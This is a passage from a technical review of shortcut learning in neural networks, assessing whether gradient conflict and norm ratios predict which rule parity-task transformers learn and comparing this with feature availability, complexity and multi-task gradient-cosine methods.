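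Resolved conflict does not predict success across settings. At r = 0.5, the two-layer, two-head runs ended with an average cosine of 0.122 and a standard deviation of 0.128. Most of them were therefore above −0.1, the level at which Chou and Hoang count conflict as resolved, but none succeeded. The one-layer, one-head networks at the same r ended with more conflict and succeeded in a third of runs. The two-layer measurements contradict the explanation, given in parts of the paper, that balanced training fails because the gradients remain opposed throughout.

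### Norm ratios in the trapped runs

The one-layer, one-head networks at r = 0.7 and 0.9 almost all kept relying on the shortcut. Their norm ratios are close to r/(1 − r), the value at which the two groups' contributions to the training gradient cancel:

| r | Measured ratio (± standard deviation) | Ratio at a stationary point |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.996 ± 0.522 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 2.366 ± 0.429 | 2.33 |
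| 0.9 | 8.843 ± 0.691 | 9 |

All three averages are within 2% of the predicted value. The match at r = 0.5 is the least informative, because two equally common groups would tend to have similar gradient norms anyway and a third of those runs succeeded. At r = 0.9, the cosine was also close to −1 and varied little between runs (−0.978 ± 0.009). When the two average gradients are weighted by 0.9 and 0.1 and added, the sum is about a fifth as long as the shortcut-consistent group's weighted gradient. The two groups' contributions therefore mostly cancelled, as expected in a stalled run.

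This comparison uses held-out gradients, but the cancellation condition applies to training gradients. The close match suggests that these networks behaved much the same on new sequences as on training sequences, unlike the linear model of Puli and colleagues, which memorised the exceptions.

At r = 0.9, a network that relies only on the shortcut should assign 90% probability to the label the shortcut predicts, as at the balance point in the XOR model. Its loss on shortcut-consistent sequences is then about 0.11, so saturation is only partial.

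### Whether amplification explains recovery

Chou and Hoang interpret a high norm ratio as amplification of the anti-shortcut signal, which they say drives the change to the intended rule. But at r = 0.9, a ratio of 9 only offsets the anti-shortcut group being nine times smaller. The two groups' contributions to the weight update are equal in size, so the anti-shortcut group has no advantage.

The trapped one-layer networks also show that amplification isn't sufficient for recovery. Their anti-shortcut gradients were about nine times as long as their shortcut-consistent ones, yet no run at r = 0.9 recovered. Chou and Hoang would attribute this to limited capacity, which is possible. But then trapped and recovering networks may both have a high norm ratio, and some other factor determines which recover.

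The average ratio of 16.8 in two-layer networks at r = 0.9 is well above 9, but it provides less support than its size suggests because it was measured at the end of training, when 23 of the 30 runs had already succeeded. In a run that has solved both groups, both gradients are small, so their ratio is unstable. The standard deviation of 12.7 is consistent with this.

A better test would measure the ratio just before anti-shortcut accuracy begins to rise. With a cosine near −1, a ratio clearly above 9 at that point would mean training had begun to lower the anti-shortcut loss while raising the other group's loss. A ratio of 9 would mean recovery began with the groups in balance, as in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simplified XOR model, where both groups contribute equally to the growth of the intended feature.

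Saturation also occurs outside parity tasks. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) measured the average length of single-example gradients on CivilComments, a dataset of online comments. In an ordinary classifier, the majority group's gradients quickly vanished, while the minority group's started large and eventually decayed. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* adds theoretical support by proving that, under a constant kernel, growth in the majority group's margins always slows at the start of training. Growth in the minority group's margins can speed up if the shortcut is strong.

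But saturation had the opposite role in the comments experiment. The paper compared the ordinary classifier with a generative one, which learns to model the text of each class. The generative classifier's gradients had similar lengths in both groups and grew slightly during training, and it relied less on shortcuts. The paper's explanation amounts to gradient starvation, in which the vanishing majority gradient is an obstacle, whereas Chou and Hoang think the same asymmetry helps. Neither paper isolates the asymmetry's effect, because a generative classifier differs from an ordinary one in more than its gradients, and changing r also changes the training data.

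### Labels with three classes

Chou and Hoang also trained networks to give the remainder when the sum is divided by three. The shortcut was the remainder of the first or the largest integer. With three classes, an uninformative shortcut is right a third of the time, so the neutral setting is r = 0.33. At r = 0.15 the shortcut is right less often than chance, and at r = 0.50 more often. These are the percentages of successful runs at a weight decay of 0.1:

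| Network | First integer, r = 0.15 / 0.33 / 0.50 | Largest integer, r = 0.15 / 0.33 / 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head | 23 / 37 / 37 | 27 / 7 / 50 |
| 1 layer, 2 heads | 30 / 0 / 7 | 0 / 0 / 7 |
| 2 layers, 1 head | 83 / 0 / 80 | 10 / 0 / 0 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads | 93 / 0 / 90 | 27 / 3 / 17 |

When the first integer was the shortcut, two-layer networks succeeded in at least 80% of runs on either side of the neutral setting, but in none at the neutral setting itself. Chou and Hoang conclude that success depends on how far r is from chance, in either direction, and suggest that one group saturates in both cases.

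Saturation is very unlikely to be the reason here. At r = 0.15, the first integer only makes one class less likely. A network that uses only this integer can be right at most 42.5% of the time, and its average loss can fall only from 1.10, the value for guessing, to 1.01 (our calculation). At r = 0.50, the best such network still has a loss of 0.69 on shortcut-consistent sequences. Neither group comes close to zero loss before the network learns more than the shortcut, yet these settings have the highest success rates on any task with integers up to 19. The paper gives no gradient measurements for the three-class tasks, so we also don't know whether conflict followed the same course there.

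Results on the task with the largest integer as the shortcut are a problem for the capacity explanation. At r = 0.50, half of the one-layer, one-head runs succeeded, compared with 17% of the two-layer, two-head runs and none of the two-layer, one-head runs. The smallest network still did better at a weight decay of 0.4, succeeding in 37% of runs compared with 3% for the two-layer, two-head network. Chou and Hoang attribute the weaker effect on this task to a harder sum and a noisier shortcut. Both would make success rarer overall, but neither explains why the smallest network did best.

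### Why balanced data may fail

If conflict isn't what holds back two-layer networks at r = 0.5, they may be memorising the training set. This is a conjecture, because Chou and Hoang never report training accuracy. A network that had memorised the set would classify nearly every training sequence correctly but perform at about chance on new ones.

The networks are large enough to memorize the training labels. Assuming standard transformer layers, they would have about 34,000 weights with one layer and 67,000 with two. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) trained small transformers on random labels and found that they could store about 0.78 bits per weight. At that rate, the networks could store about 27,000 and 53,000 bits, while the training labels take up only 16,384 bits, one per example. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) gives a higher estimate for language models,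 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight.

Several results fit the conjecture. At r = 0.5, the smallest network succeeded most often and the two-layer, two-head network never succeeded. The latter no longer failed with integers from 0 to 10, where the training set covers up to 10% of the possible sequences instead of 0.5%. Memorisation would also explain the gradients. A network that has memorised its training set and ignores the shortcut should respond the same way to new sequences from both groups. Its group gradients on held-out data should then be similar in length and not strongly opposed, which matches the measured norm ratio of 0.987 and cosine of 0.122.

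The weight decay results are evidence against the conjecture. Weight decay usually discourages memorisation, but raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 produced only one success in 30 in the two-layer, two-head network. In the one-layer, one-head network, the same increase reduced successes from ten to none.

Memorisation by itself also can't explain the effect of r. At r = 0.9, a network could learn the shortcut and memorise only the exceptions, which are about a tenth of the training set. That takes less capacity than memorising every label, yet 77% of the two-layer, two-head runs found the intended rule. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* treats training as a race between memorising and learning the general rule. In those terms, something about the data at r = 0.9 must make the rule quicker to learn.

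### What the shortcut may teach

The shortcut may help because learning it requires learning part of the intended rule. To use the parity of the largest integer, a network has to encode which integers are odd. It needs the same encoding to find the parity of the sum. At r = 0.5, the label is independent of any four of the five integers, so the network gets hardly any signal for learning parity until it combines all five.

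An older experiment shows how much such partial signals can matter. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019), in *Learning Boolean Circuits with Neural Networks*, trained a network on the parity of 5 relevant bits among 128. Training failed completely when every bit was equally likely to take either value, but the network learned a perfect solution when each bit had a 60% chance of being 1. The bias gives each relevant bit a slight correlation with the label, which gradient descent can use. The data had no planted shortcut, so the result doesn't depend on a conflict between shortcut-consistent and anti-shortcut examples. Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, study the general idea that training on a distribution other than the target can make a hard function learnable.

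However, what a network learns from biased data doesn't always carry over to unbiased data. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) found that networks trained on strongly biased bits identified which bits mattered but still made errors on uniformly random inputs. The paper attributes these errors to the biased training set having almost no inputs with about as many ones as zeros. This problem is smaller in Chou and Hoang's task, where a tenth of the training sequences are anti-shortcut even at r = 0.9.

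Their analysis of attention heads somewhat supports this explanation. They measured whether each head attends more to larger integers, which the shortcut requires, and whether the information it passes on distinguishes odd from even integers. Both measures are rank correlations, and the parity measure can't exceed 0.867.

| Network and r | Attention to larger integers: peak | Attention to larger integers: end of training | Parity measure at the attention peak |
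|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 1 head, 0.5 | 0.213 | 0.111 | 0.033 |
| 1 layer, 1 head, 0.9 | 0.987 | 0.971 | 0.741 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads, 0.5 | 0.295 | 0.217 | 0.290 |
| 2 layers, 2 heads, 0.9 | 0.979 | 0.682 | 0.800 |

When the preference for large integers peaked, the heads already encoded parity strongly at r = 0.9 but hardly at all at r = 0.5. In the two-layer, two-head runs at r = 0.9, the preference then weakened, and the parity measure rose to 0.864, almost the maximum, by the time the networks succeeded. The trapped one-layer networks kept the preference, and their parity measure fell to 0.628.

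A high score doesn't show that the attention head itself computes the shortcut. One-layer networks placed almost no attention on the largest integer, even though their scores were near 1 and their predictions depended on that integer. Chou and Hoang suggest that these networks encode size in the representation of each integer, before attention acts on it.

Chou and Hoang also recorded when the first attention head began to support the intended rule. A head qualified if switching it off lowered accuracy on both groups by similar amounts and if swapping its activity between the groups preserved its function. At r = 0.9, two-layer networks formed such a head at epoch 960 on average with two heads per layer and at epoch 3,226 with one. Chou and Hoang suggest that one head specialises in the shortcut while the growing anti-shortcut gradient trains the other. They don't report the per-head gradients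 that would test this, and the times vary widely, with a standard deviation of 1,331 epochs around the mean of 960. One qualifying head isn't enough for success, since some two-layer, two-head runs at r = 0.5 formed one but never succeeded.

The idea that networks learn parity from the shortcut also fits the three-class results. The first integer is informative when r is above or below 0.33, but not at 0.33, and the network has to encode remainders to use it. This explanation doesn't require any group to saturate. But it doesn't explain why one-layer networks that encode parity keep using the shortcut at r = 0.9, or why a third of them learn the intended rule without the shortcut at r = 0.5.

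A shortcut unrelated to parity would separate the two explanations. For example, an experimenter could select training sequences so that the label matches whether the largest integer is at least 17, which is true of about 56% of random sequences. The network could saturate on this shortcut without learning to tell odd from even. If raising r still helped two-layer networks, saturation would be a more plausible cause. If it no longer helped, the benefit in the original task probably came from learning parity. Chou and Hoang did not vary one of these factors while holding the other fixed, or change the gradients directly. In their design, raising r simultaneously changes the information in the data, the degree of saturation and the balance between the two groups.

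## Whether feature simplicity and data composition predict the outcome better

In Chou and Hoang's parity experiments, the shortcut share and network size are enough to roughly predict the outcome. Two-layer, two-head networks succeeded in 23 of 30 runs at r = 0.9 and in none at r = 0.5. To add predictive value, a gradient measurement has to improve on such forecasts.

### Predictivity and availability

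*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it gives the label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. With coloured digits at r = 0.99, colour is less predictive than the digit but more available.

The paper uses artificial data to vary predictivity and availability separately. Each example starts as two numbers, one for the shortcut and one for the intended feature. Each number is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ for one class and −μ for the other, and variance 1. A feature's predictivity is the probability that the sign of its number matches the label, which depends on μ (μ = 1.28 gives 0.9). The paper then multiplies each number by an amplification factor and embeds both in a 100-dimensional input. Amplifying a feature more makes it more available, and passing it through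 a few layers of a random nonlinear network makes it less available.

Both features are noisy, so even the best possible classifier may rely partly on the shortcut. The paper therefore measures how much more closely a network's answers follow the shortcut than the intended feature, then subtracts the same measure for the best possible classifier. The resulting bias score ranges from −1 to +1.

When the two features were equally predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more amplified. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive, and one such network had a bias of 0.53. Bias was greater in deeper networks and much smaller in linear ones.

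The paper also derives a rule for very wide networks with one hidden layer. A linear network shows no preference for the more available feature, but a ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ. By our calculation, if the intended feature has a predictivity of 0.9, a shortcut with 0.85 needs 1.24 times as much amplification for the network to prefer it, and a shortcut with 0.6 needs about 5 times as much. These thresholds are rough because the derivation approximates the network's kernel and assumes that examples of a class lie close together. The rule gives the direction of the preference but little idea of its size, since the difference between the features first appears in a ninth derivative.

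Availability is harder to measure in photographs. In the paper's experiment, ResNet-18 networks learned to classify waterbirds and landbirds, with the bird's predictivity fixed at 0.99 and the background's varied. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where it contradicted the bird fell by more than it would for the best classifier. The paper concludes that the background is more available than the bird. This explains the result but doesn't predict it, because availability is inferred from the result itself. Direct changes to the images give better evidence. Enlarging the birds, removing patches of the background and removing the background's colour all raised accuracy on the contradictory images.

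### Measuring availability before training

A predictor has to be available before the outcome is known. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen used images of shapes that varied in colour and texture. They measured how well a linear classifier could read each feature from the upper layers of an untrained network. In two standard architectures, colour was the easiest to read, followed by shape and then texture.

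When two features predicted the label equally well in the training images, the trained networks represented colour much better than shape, and shape much better than texture. This was the same order as before training. Sometimes the less well represented feature was harder to decode than in the untrained network, even though it predicted the label perfectly. The agreement is encouraging but covers only two pairs of features.

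A second task tested whether networks would rely on an easier feature over a more reliable one. Each input had 32 bits, half carrying a feature that a linear model can extract and half carrying a feature that requires XOR. The XOR feature matched the label on 90% of examples, but networks relied more on the linear feature even when it matched on only 80%. If the two features' errors were independent, the most accurate rule would follow the XOR feature whenever the two disagreed. Networks again preferred the feature that was easier to read from the untrained network.

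In the two-weight model, availability also determines the conflict, because the strength of the colour signal, k, sets both colour's head start and the cosine. An experimenter who knows k therefore learns nothing more from the cosine. If larger networks behave similarly, a strongly negative cosine early in training may only mean that the shortcut is more available, which an experimenter could have found by testing the untrained network.

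### How complexity and the shortcut share slow learning

*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) examines how long the intended feature takes to learn. In the main task, the intended feature and the shortcut are parities of two separate sets of bits, and a parity of more bits is more complex. The paper also uses "staircase" functions, which a network can learn one bit at a time. Most of the networks had two layers and 100 neurons, and were trained on new examples at every step, so they couldn't memorise exceptions.

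For parities, they derived how much larger the first gradient is for each feature's bits than for irrelevant ones. The shortcut's advantage is proportional to r − ½ but also depends steeply on the difference in complexity. With 51 input bits, a two-bit shortcut and a four-bit intended feature, the shortcut's gradient is 47 × (2r − 1) times as large as the intended feature's for the neurons they analysed (our calculation from their formula). It's larger at any r above about 0.51, and about 38 times as large at r = 0.9. In this task, complexity affects which feature the network learns first far more than the shortcut share does.

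The shortcut share matters more once the network has learned the shortcut. The average remaining error is then 2r(1 − r), as at the balance point in the XOR equations, compared with ½ without a useful shortcut. The gradient for the intended feature is therefore 4r(1 − r) times its size without a useful shortcut.

The table gives this factor and two other quantities calculated from the paper's formulas: the shortcut's contribution to the margin before the network has learned the intended feature, and its contribution once the intended feature gives very large margins.

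| r | Gradient factor, 4r(1 − r) | Shortcut's contribution, early | Shortcut's contribution, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.55 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 2.20 | 1.10 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 4.60 | 2.30 |

At this stage, the cosine between the group gradients is close to −1 for every value of r, while the gradient factor falls from 0.96 to 0.04. Here the composition of the data, unlike the cosine, predicts how fast the network will learn the intended feature.

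Experiments broadly supported the theory. Qiu and colleagues counted the epochs until the network's answers reached a correlation of 0.95 with the intended feature, and repeated the main measurements 30 times. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the intended feature slowed learning substantially. Raising r had little effect up to a threshold and then lengthened training sharply. The gradient factor may explain part of this, because it changes slowly near r = 0.5 and quickly near 1.

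With unlimited new data, the networks eventually learned the intended feature perfectly, even at r = 0.99. In that setting, complexity and r predicted how long a network would take to learn the feature, but not which rule it would end with. A network that learns slowly may still fail to learn the intended feature if training stops early or data runs out, and the slower networks also did worse on datasets of limited size.

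### Separate neurons and persistent shortcuts

Qiu and colleagues tracked the weights of individual neurons and found that some concentrated their weight on the shortcut's bits early and almost always kept it there, while others developed large weights on the intended feature's bits later. In image networks, no input belongs to only one feature, so they refitted the last layer once for each feature. Few neurons had large weights in both refitted layers.

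They also proved that a neuron can become unable to learn the intended feature. If each of its weights on the shortcut's bits is larger than all its weights on the intended bits combined, the shortcut alone decides whether the neuron fires, and the gradient on the intended bits is zero. This is an extreme case of the cancellation described earlier for XOR. Such neurons take up capacity, so a small network might never learn the intended feature.

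The shortcut often stayed in the network after the intended feature had been learned. At high r, it remained easy to read from the last hidden layer after long training, even with regularisation. At r of about 0.6, it faded as the intended feature grew. Qiu and colleagues attribute the persistence to limited training time, and state that the shortcut's best contribution goes to zero as the intended feature's margin grows without limit. But minimising their loss formula gives a contribution that falls only to half its early value, as the last column of the table shows. This matches the behaviour of the simplified XOR equations.

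A shortcut can persist without causing errors. At r = 0.9, an intended feature that contributes a margin of 4 outweighs a shortcut that contributes about 1.1, so the network still classifies anti-shortcut examples correctly, but less confidently. A measure that predicts anti-shortcut accuracy may therefore not predict how much the shortcut influences the output.

The complexity gap also affects whether conflict can be measured without group labels. Some methods train a network briefly and use its behaviour to guess which examples are anti-shortcut. This worked for parities when the shortcut was much simpler than the intended feature. On the staircase task and a harder image task, the guessed and true groups shared less than half of their combined examples. Group gradients computed from such guesses would mix the two groups.

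### One strength score for each feature

Researchers have also tried to summarise each feature in a single number, its feature strength. They fine-tuned a language model with 1.7 billion parameters to separate two classes of text that differed in two features, such as Spanish code and English prose. They then had the model classify Spanish prose and English code. The average log-odds on these passages showed how strongly the model followed language rather than the presence of code. The study covered 37 features and 663 pairs. For each pair, the researchers trained on both combinations, which in this example means they also trained on English code against Spanish prose.

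The score works like a chess rating. Each feature gets a strength, and a least-squares fit chooses the strengths so that their differences match the measured margins as closely as possible across all pairs. For instance, if language beats code by 6 and code beats lying by 4, the model should follow language over lying by about 10.

To test the score, the researchers left out one pair at a time, fitted the strengths to the rest and predicted the missing result. They predicted the winning feature correctly for 92.4% of pairs, and for 96.5% with probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the activations of a frozen model. This method predicts behaviour on out-of-distribution text, but it requires results from many other trained classifiers.

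A measurement that takes less compute predicts the outcome nearly as well in some cases. A probe's preference closely followed how much each feature changed the model's average activations, which researchers can measure before training a classifier. For fine-tuning, the rank correlation between this change and feature strength was 0.63 when the change was averaged over the passage and 0.85 when it was measured at the position where the model gives its answer.

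The score has several limits as a rival to gradient conflict:

- The training data had no exceptions, so there was no anti-shortcut group whose gradient could conflict with the other. When the researchers added exceptions, their number mattered rather than their fraction. A score fitted at r = 1 therefore can't be applied directly to other datasets, and r alone may not be enough either.
- For some pairs, the winner depended on which combination the model was trained on. Trained on confident, happy text against hedged, sad text, the model learned mood. With the moods swapped, it learned confidence. One number per feature can't represent this.
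- When two features had similar strengths, retraining on the same data sometimes changed the winner. About 40% of these fine-tuning runs gave the same answer to nearly every passage.

The results also need independent checking. AI agents ran most of the experiments, and the researchers didn't review the code in detail. They thought at least one of their conclusions was probably wrong, although they were fairly confident in the overall picture.

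### Preferences that reverse during training

A fixed score can't describe a network whose preference changes during training. Jain, Nobahari and colleagues analysed such a case in *Bias in Motion*. They trained a linear classifier with squared error on two groups of points, each with its own labelling rule, using a new example at every step. When the input has very many dimensions, training follows equations that they could solve exactly.

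Class imbalance affects the early part of training. If most points in a group have the same label, the position of the group's centre predicts the label and acts as a shortcut. The classifier learns this shortcut on a timescale of 1/[η(v + Δ)] and the intended rule on a timescale of 1/(ηΔ), where η is the learning rate, v is the scaled squared distance of the centres from the origin, and Δ is the variance within groups. In an example with v = 16 and Δ = 0.1, the shortcut was right on 90% of points, and the classifier learned it about 160 times faster than the intended rule but later abandoned it almost completely.

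Next, the error falls faster for the group whose points vary more, roughly in proportion to the standard deviation. Group size matters only at the end, when the classifier favours the group whose share of the data multiplied by its standard deviation is larger.

Jain and colleagues tested this with a two-layer network that had to detect rotated digits. One group made up 10% of the data and had inputs five times as large as the other's. The theory predicts that the small group has the advantage early in training and the large group has it at the end. The late advantage depends on each group's share of the data multiplied by its relative input size, which is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for the small group and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for the large one. The two groups' losses, averaged over 100 runs, crossed as predicted. On CIFAR-10 photographs, changing the groups' sizes hardly affected the loss curves until late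 in training.

These results are a reason for caution about early measurements, including gradient norms. In a linear model, an example's gradient is its error times its input, so a group of brighter images has larger gradients than a darker group even if the model is equally wrong about both. A high ratio between the groups' gradient norms early in training could reflect brightness and have little to do with which feature the network ends up relying on.

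The later phases don't apply directly to shortcuts, however. They concern groups with different labelling rules, whereas one rule fits both groups of coloured digits. Training there also uses new examples at every step, which rules out the memorisation that let the linear model of Puli and colleagues keep its shortcut.

### What differs between seeds

All these predictors use information that is the same for every run of an experiment. In Chou and Hoang's experiments, the training and test sets were fixed and the seed varied, so the predictors can give only a probability of success. A forecast that all two-layer, two-head runs at r = 0.9 will succeed is right for 77% of them but can't identify the seven failures.

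In the published results, 82 of 360 runs succeeded across the 12 settings with the largest integer as the shortcut and a weight decay of 0.1. Knowing each setting's exact success rate would account for about 31% of the variance in success (our calculation). The other 69% is variation among runs with the same network, r and data. A measurement taken during training could help predict which of these runs succeed, even if it adds nothing to comparisons between settings.

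Seeds probably matter most when the intended feature is hard or the two features are closely matched. Hermann and Lampinen compared how pairs of separately trained networks represented the same images, and found a correlation of 0.62 for networks trained on shape but only 0.41 for those trained on texture, the hardest of the three features. In the fine-tuned language models that changed their preference when retrained, the two features were closely matched.

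Some of the variation between seeds may be measurable before training, because each seed gives a different untrained network and the intended feature may be easier to read from some than from others. In the simplified XOR equations, a tenfold smaller starting signal delays recovery by a predictable amount. Hermann and Lampinen kept the starting weights the same across their image experiments, so they did not test whether such differences predict which runs succeed. How easily the feature can be read from the untrained network would be a hard baseline for the cosine to beat, because it uses information about the individual seed but needs no training.

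Monin comes closest to a seed-level test of measurements taken during training. Small convolutional networks learned to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in images where a coloured corner pixel always gave the label. On images without the pixel, some seeds lost accuracy early, some late and some not at all. The predictor used the previous 100 training steps to forecast whether a lasting accuracy gap of more than five percentage points between images with and without the pixel would begin within the next 200 steps. Half the test cases were positive, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

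| Measurements used | New runs, same architecture | Different architecture |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 74% | 58% |
| Confidence and entropy | 66% | 65% |
| Gradient and weight sizes and changes | 65% | 38% |
| Training time only | 50% | 50% |

The third row shows that gradient and weight measurements can contain information about individual runs that the data and architecture can't provide. But the predictor based on them did worse than guessing on the second architecture, so the relationship it had learned no longer held. The lengths of gradients and weight vectors depend on the architecture. The cosine doesn't depend on overall scale and might transfer better, but Monin recorded only the gradient's length.

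The cosine between groups couldn't have been measured on these training sets because every image was shortcut-consistent. The test also concerns when a run will fail more than whether it will. Monin trained the predictor only on runs that eventually failed and excluded those that failed too early to give a usable history. There is some evidence on whether the predictor can tell if a run will fail. In runs with no observed failure, the full predictor raised false alarms in about 3% of the periods it checked, compared with 75% to 82% for predictions based only on the current values of the same measurements.

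Chou and Hoang's two-layer, one-head networks at r = 0.9 would suit a direct test of the cosine. They succeeded in 16 of 30 runs, so the setting alone barely predicts whether a run will succeed. An experimenter could record the cosine, the norm ratio and the anti-shortcut loss at a fixed early epoch, exclude runs that had already begun to recover, and fit a forecast to half of the remaining seeds. The experimenter could then test on the other half whether adding the cosine improves a forecast that already includes the anti-shortcut loss. Thirty runs would be too few, because even a simple correlation must exceed about 0.36 to stand out from chance in a sample of that size.

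## Whether gradient conflict predicts outcomes in multi-task learning

Researchers have tested gradient conflict as a predictor for longer in multi-task learning than in work on shortcuts. In multi-task learning, they want to predict negative transfer, where a network does worse on a task when trained on it alongside another task than when trained on it alone. In these tests, the cosine between two tasks' gradients has usually predicted final performance on new data poorly.

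### How far tasks resemble features

A multi-task network usually has a shared part and a separate output layer, or head, for each task. Given a street photograph, one head might label the objects while another estimates their distances. The two answers are compatible, so a large enough network can get both right.

A shortcut and an intended rule share a single output. If most red digits in the training set are sevens, the colour rule and the digit rule give different answers for a red three, and the network can't follow both. The analogy with multi-task learning works better if each task corresponds to a group of examples, such as the red sevens or the red threes, instead of a rule, because the digit rule classifies both groups correctly.

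The usual definition of negative transfer, in which joint training gives worse results than separate training, doesn't suit the study of shortcuts. In Chou and Hoang's parity task, the label of an anti-shortcut example is always the opposite of what the shortcut predicts, so a network trained only on those examples could score 100% on new ones by reversing the shortcut. Adding the shortcut-consistent examples couldn't improve that score, even if it led the network to the intended rule. Researchers studying shortcuts therefore have to predict which rule the network learns, and accuracy on both groups of examples shows this better than a comparison with separate training.

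### A rule for ignoring a conflicting task

In *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) considered a main task trained alongside an auxiliary task whose only purpose is to help with the main one. They proposed using the auxiliary gradient only when its cosine with the main gradient is zero or positive. In their example, the model has a single weight θ, the main loss is (θ − 10)² and the auxiliary loss is θ². At θ = −20, raising θ lowers both losses, so the cosine is +1. At θ = 5, raising θ lowers the main loss but raises the auxiliary loss, so the cosine is −1.

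If the dot product of the main and auxiliary losses' gradients is not negative, a small enough step on both losses lowers the main loss at least as much as a step on the main loss alone. Du and colleagues proved that training that uses the auxiliary loss only when this condition holds converges to a stationary point of the main loss, provided the steps are small enough. The proof assumes exact gradients and doesn't cover the speed of convergence or performance on new data.

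They also constructed a case where the rule slows training. The main loss is bowl-shaped on one side of a boundary, and on the other side it is nearly flat far from the minimum. The auxiliary task pulls the weights across the boundary to the flat side. This lowers the main loss, so the rule allows it, but the weights then move very slowly. By our calculation, the slope at a distance of 1.5 from the minimum is 3 on the bowl side and about 0.07 on the flat side.

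Noise in the gradients can make the rule discard useful guidance. In a simulated grid, an agent learned from rewards while also imitating a teacher. When the teacher's advice was only partly suited to the task, the agent averaged about 3 points with the rule and about 1 point when it learned from rewards alone or when the two gradients were added. When the teacher was perfect, adding the gradients worked better than the rule. Du and colleagues attribute this to noisy gradients, which made it hard to tell whether the two tasks were compatible.

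Their image experiments give some support to the cosine as a measure of relatedness. Networks learned to recognise one class of photograph, with recognising a second class as the auxiliary task. The cosine was higher for three pairs of similar classes, such as trimarans and catamarans, than for three pairs of dissimilar classes, such as traffic lights and rock pythons. It was mostly negative for the dissimilar pairs. Joint training hurt performance on a dissimilar pair. On a similar pair, it improved performance early in training, but final performance was roughly the same as with separate training.

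The rule also only partly prevented negative transfer. When the main task was reading upright digits and the auxiliary task was reading the same digits rotated by 135°, the test error was 2.11% with separate training, 2.50% with joint training and 2.37% with the rule, so the rule removed about a third of the error that joint training added.

Du and colleagues acknowledge that the cosine is a local measure. A step that raises the main loss might help later by moving the network out of a poor region, although they suspect this is less likely in large networks. They leave open the case of an auxiliary task that hurts at first but helps in the end. Chou and Hoang's two-layer networks may be an example, because a high shortcut share drove anti-shortcut accuracy towards zero early in training but made eventual success more likely.

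### Validation accuracy after one joint step

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *ForkMerge*, compared the cosine directly with performance on held-out data. They used DomainNet, a collection of about 600,000 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles. The target task was to classify either paintings or quick drawings, and the auxiliary task combined four of the other styles. The experiment had these steps:

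1. Train a network on the target task alone for 25,000 steps.
2. Draw a batch of data for each task and compute the cosine between the two gradients.
3. Take one step on the target loss plus λ times the auxiliary loss, with λ between 1/16 and 1.
4. Subtract the validation accuracy after a step on the target loss alone from the accuracy after the joint step. The difference is the transfer gain.
5. Return to the weights from step 1 and repeat with new batches.

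The cosine between the gradients was not strongly correlated with the transfer gain, and negative transfer was sometimes worse when they agreed closely. Most of the cosines were near zero, so the curves that Jiang and colleagues fitted depend on relatively few points at the extremes. The value of λ had a large effect on the gain.

They suggest that a conflicting task can act as regularisation, reducing overfitting by making the network fit the target task's training data less closely. They saw a similar pattern when they replaced the auxiliary task with a penalty on large weights. This shows that conflict can be harmless, but not that real auxiliary tasks help in the same way.

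Agreement between gradients might hurt because adding a closely aligned gradient mostly makes the step longer. Du and colleagues note that adding a perfectly aligned auxiliary gradient is equivalent to raising the learning rate. After 25,000 steps of training on the target task, longer steps could easily lower validation accuracy. This explanation is ours, and Jiang and colleagues did not test it.

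They compared Du and colleagues' rule with equal task weighting in full training runs. The first two rows of the table show the average change relative to training each task separately, and the last two show the test error when most training images had no labels.

| Benchmark | Equal weights | Ignoring conflicting gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes (NYUv2) | +0.30% | +0.09% |
| DomainNet | −9.62% | −11.0% |
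| CIFAR-10, few labels | 15.7% error | 15.0% error |
| House numbers (SVHN), few labels | 7.83% error | 7.02% error |

The rule helped on the last two benchmarks but not on the first two. The DomainNet average also doesn't show how much results differed between styles. For quick drawings, accuracy was 73.0% with separate training, 50.8% with equal weights and 56.6% with the rule. For sketches, the rule lowered accuracy from 67.0% to 62.3%. If negative cosines reliably identified harmful updates, ignoring those updates should have helped more consistently.

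The network's confidence on the target's test images tracked transfer more closely. As λ rose, confidence on paintings first increased and then fell, while the transfer gain went from positive to negative. On quick drawings, confidence fell steadily and the gain was always negative. Jiang and colleagues measured confidence after joint training, so they didn't use it to predict the gain in advance. But measuring confidence requires neither gradients nor labels, and confidence was one of the signals that carried over between architectures in Monin's shortcut experiments.

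### Conflict over whole training runs

In *Can Optimization Trajectories Explain Multi-Task Transfer?*, Mueller, Dredze and Andrews (2024) followed complete training runs with three random seeds per setting. In one experiment, they trained networks on 25,000 images of clothing and added another 25,000 with either correct or random labels. The correct labels raised test accuracy on the original task and the random ones lowered it. These differences appeared early, when the training loss was still more than 1,000 times its final value. Even at the same training loss, the runs had different test accuracies, so differences in training loss can't explain the transfer.

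Mueller and colleagues divided CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, into 20 tasks with five classes each. They chose three target tasks and trained each with randomly selected auxiliary tasks, for a total of 2, 5, 10 or 20 tasks. At every epoch, they measured conflict as the cosine between the target's gradient and the sum of all the tasks' gradients, averaged over 200 batches.

A lower cosine went with three changes in training:

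- The loss was sharper, which means that it rose more when the weights changed slightly.
- Early in training, the Fisher information was higher. This is the average squared length of the gradient when the labels come from the network's own predictions.
- The gradients of individual examples varied more.

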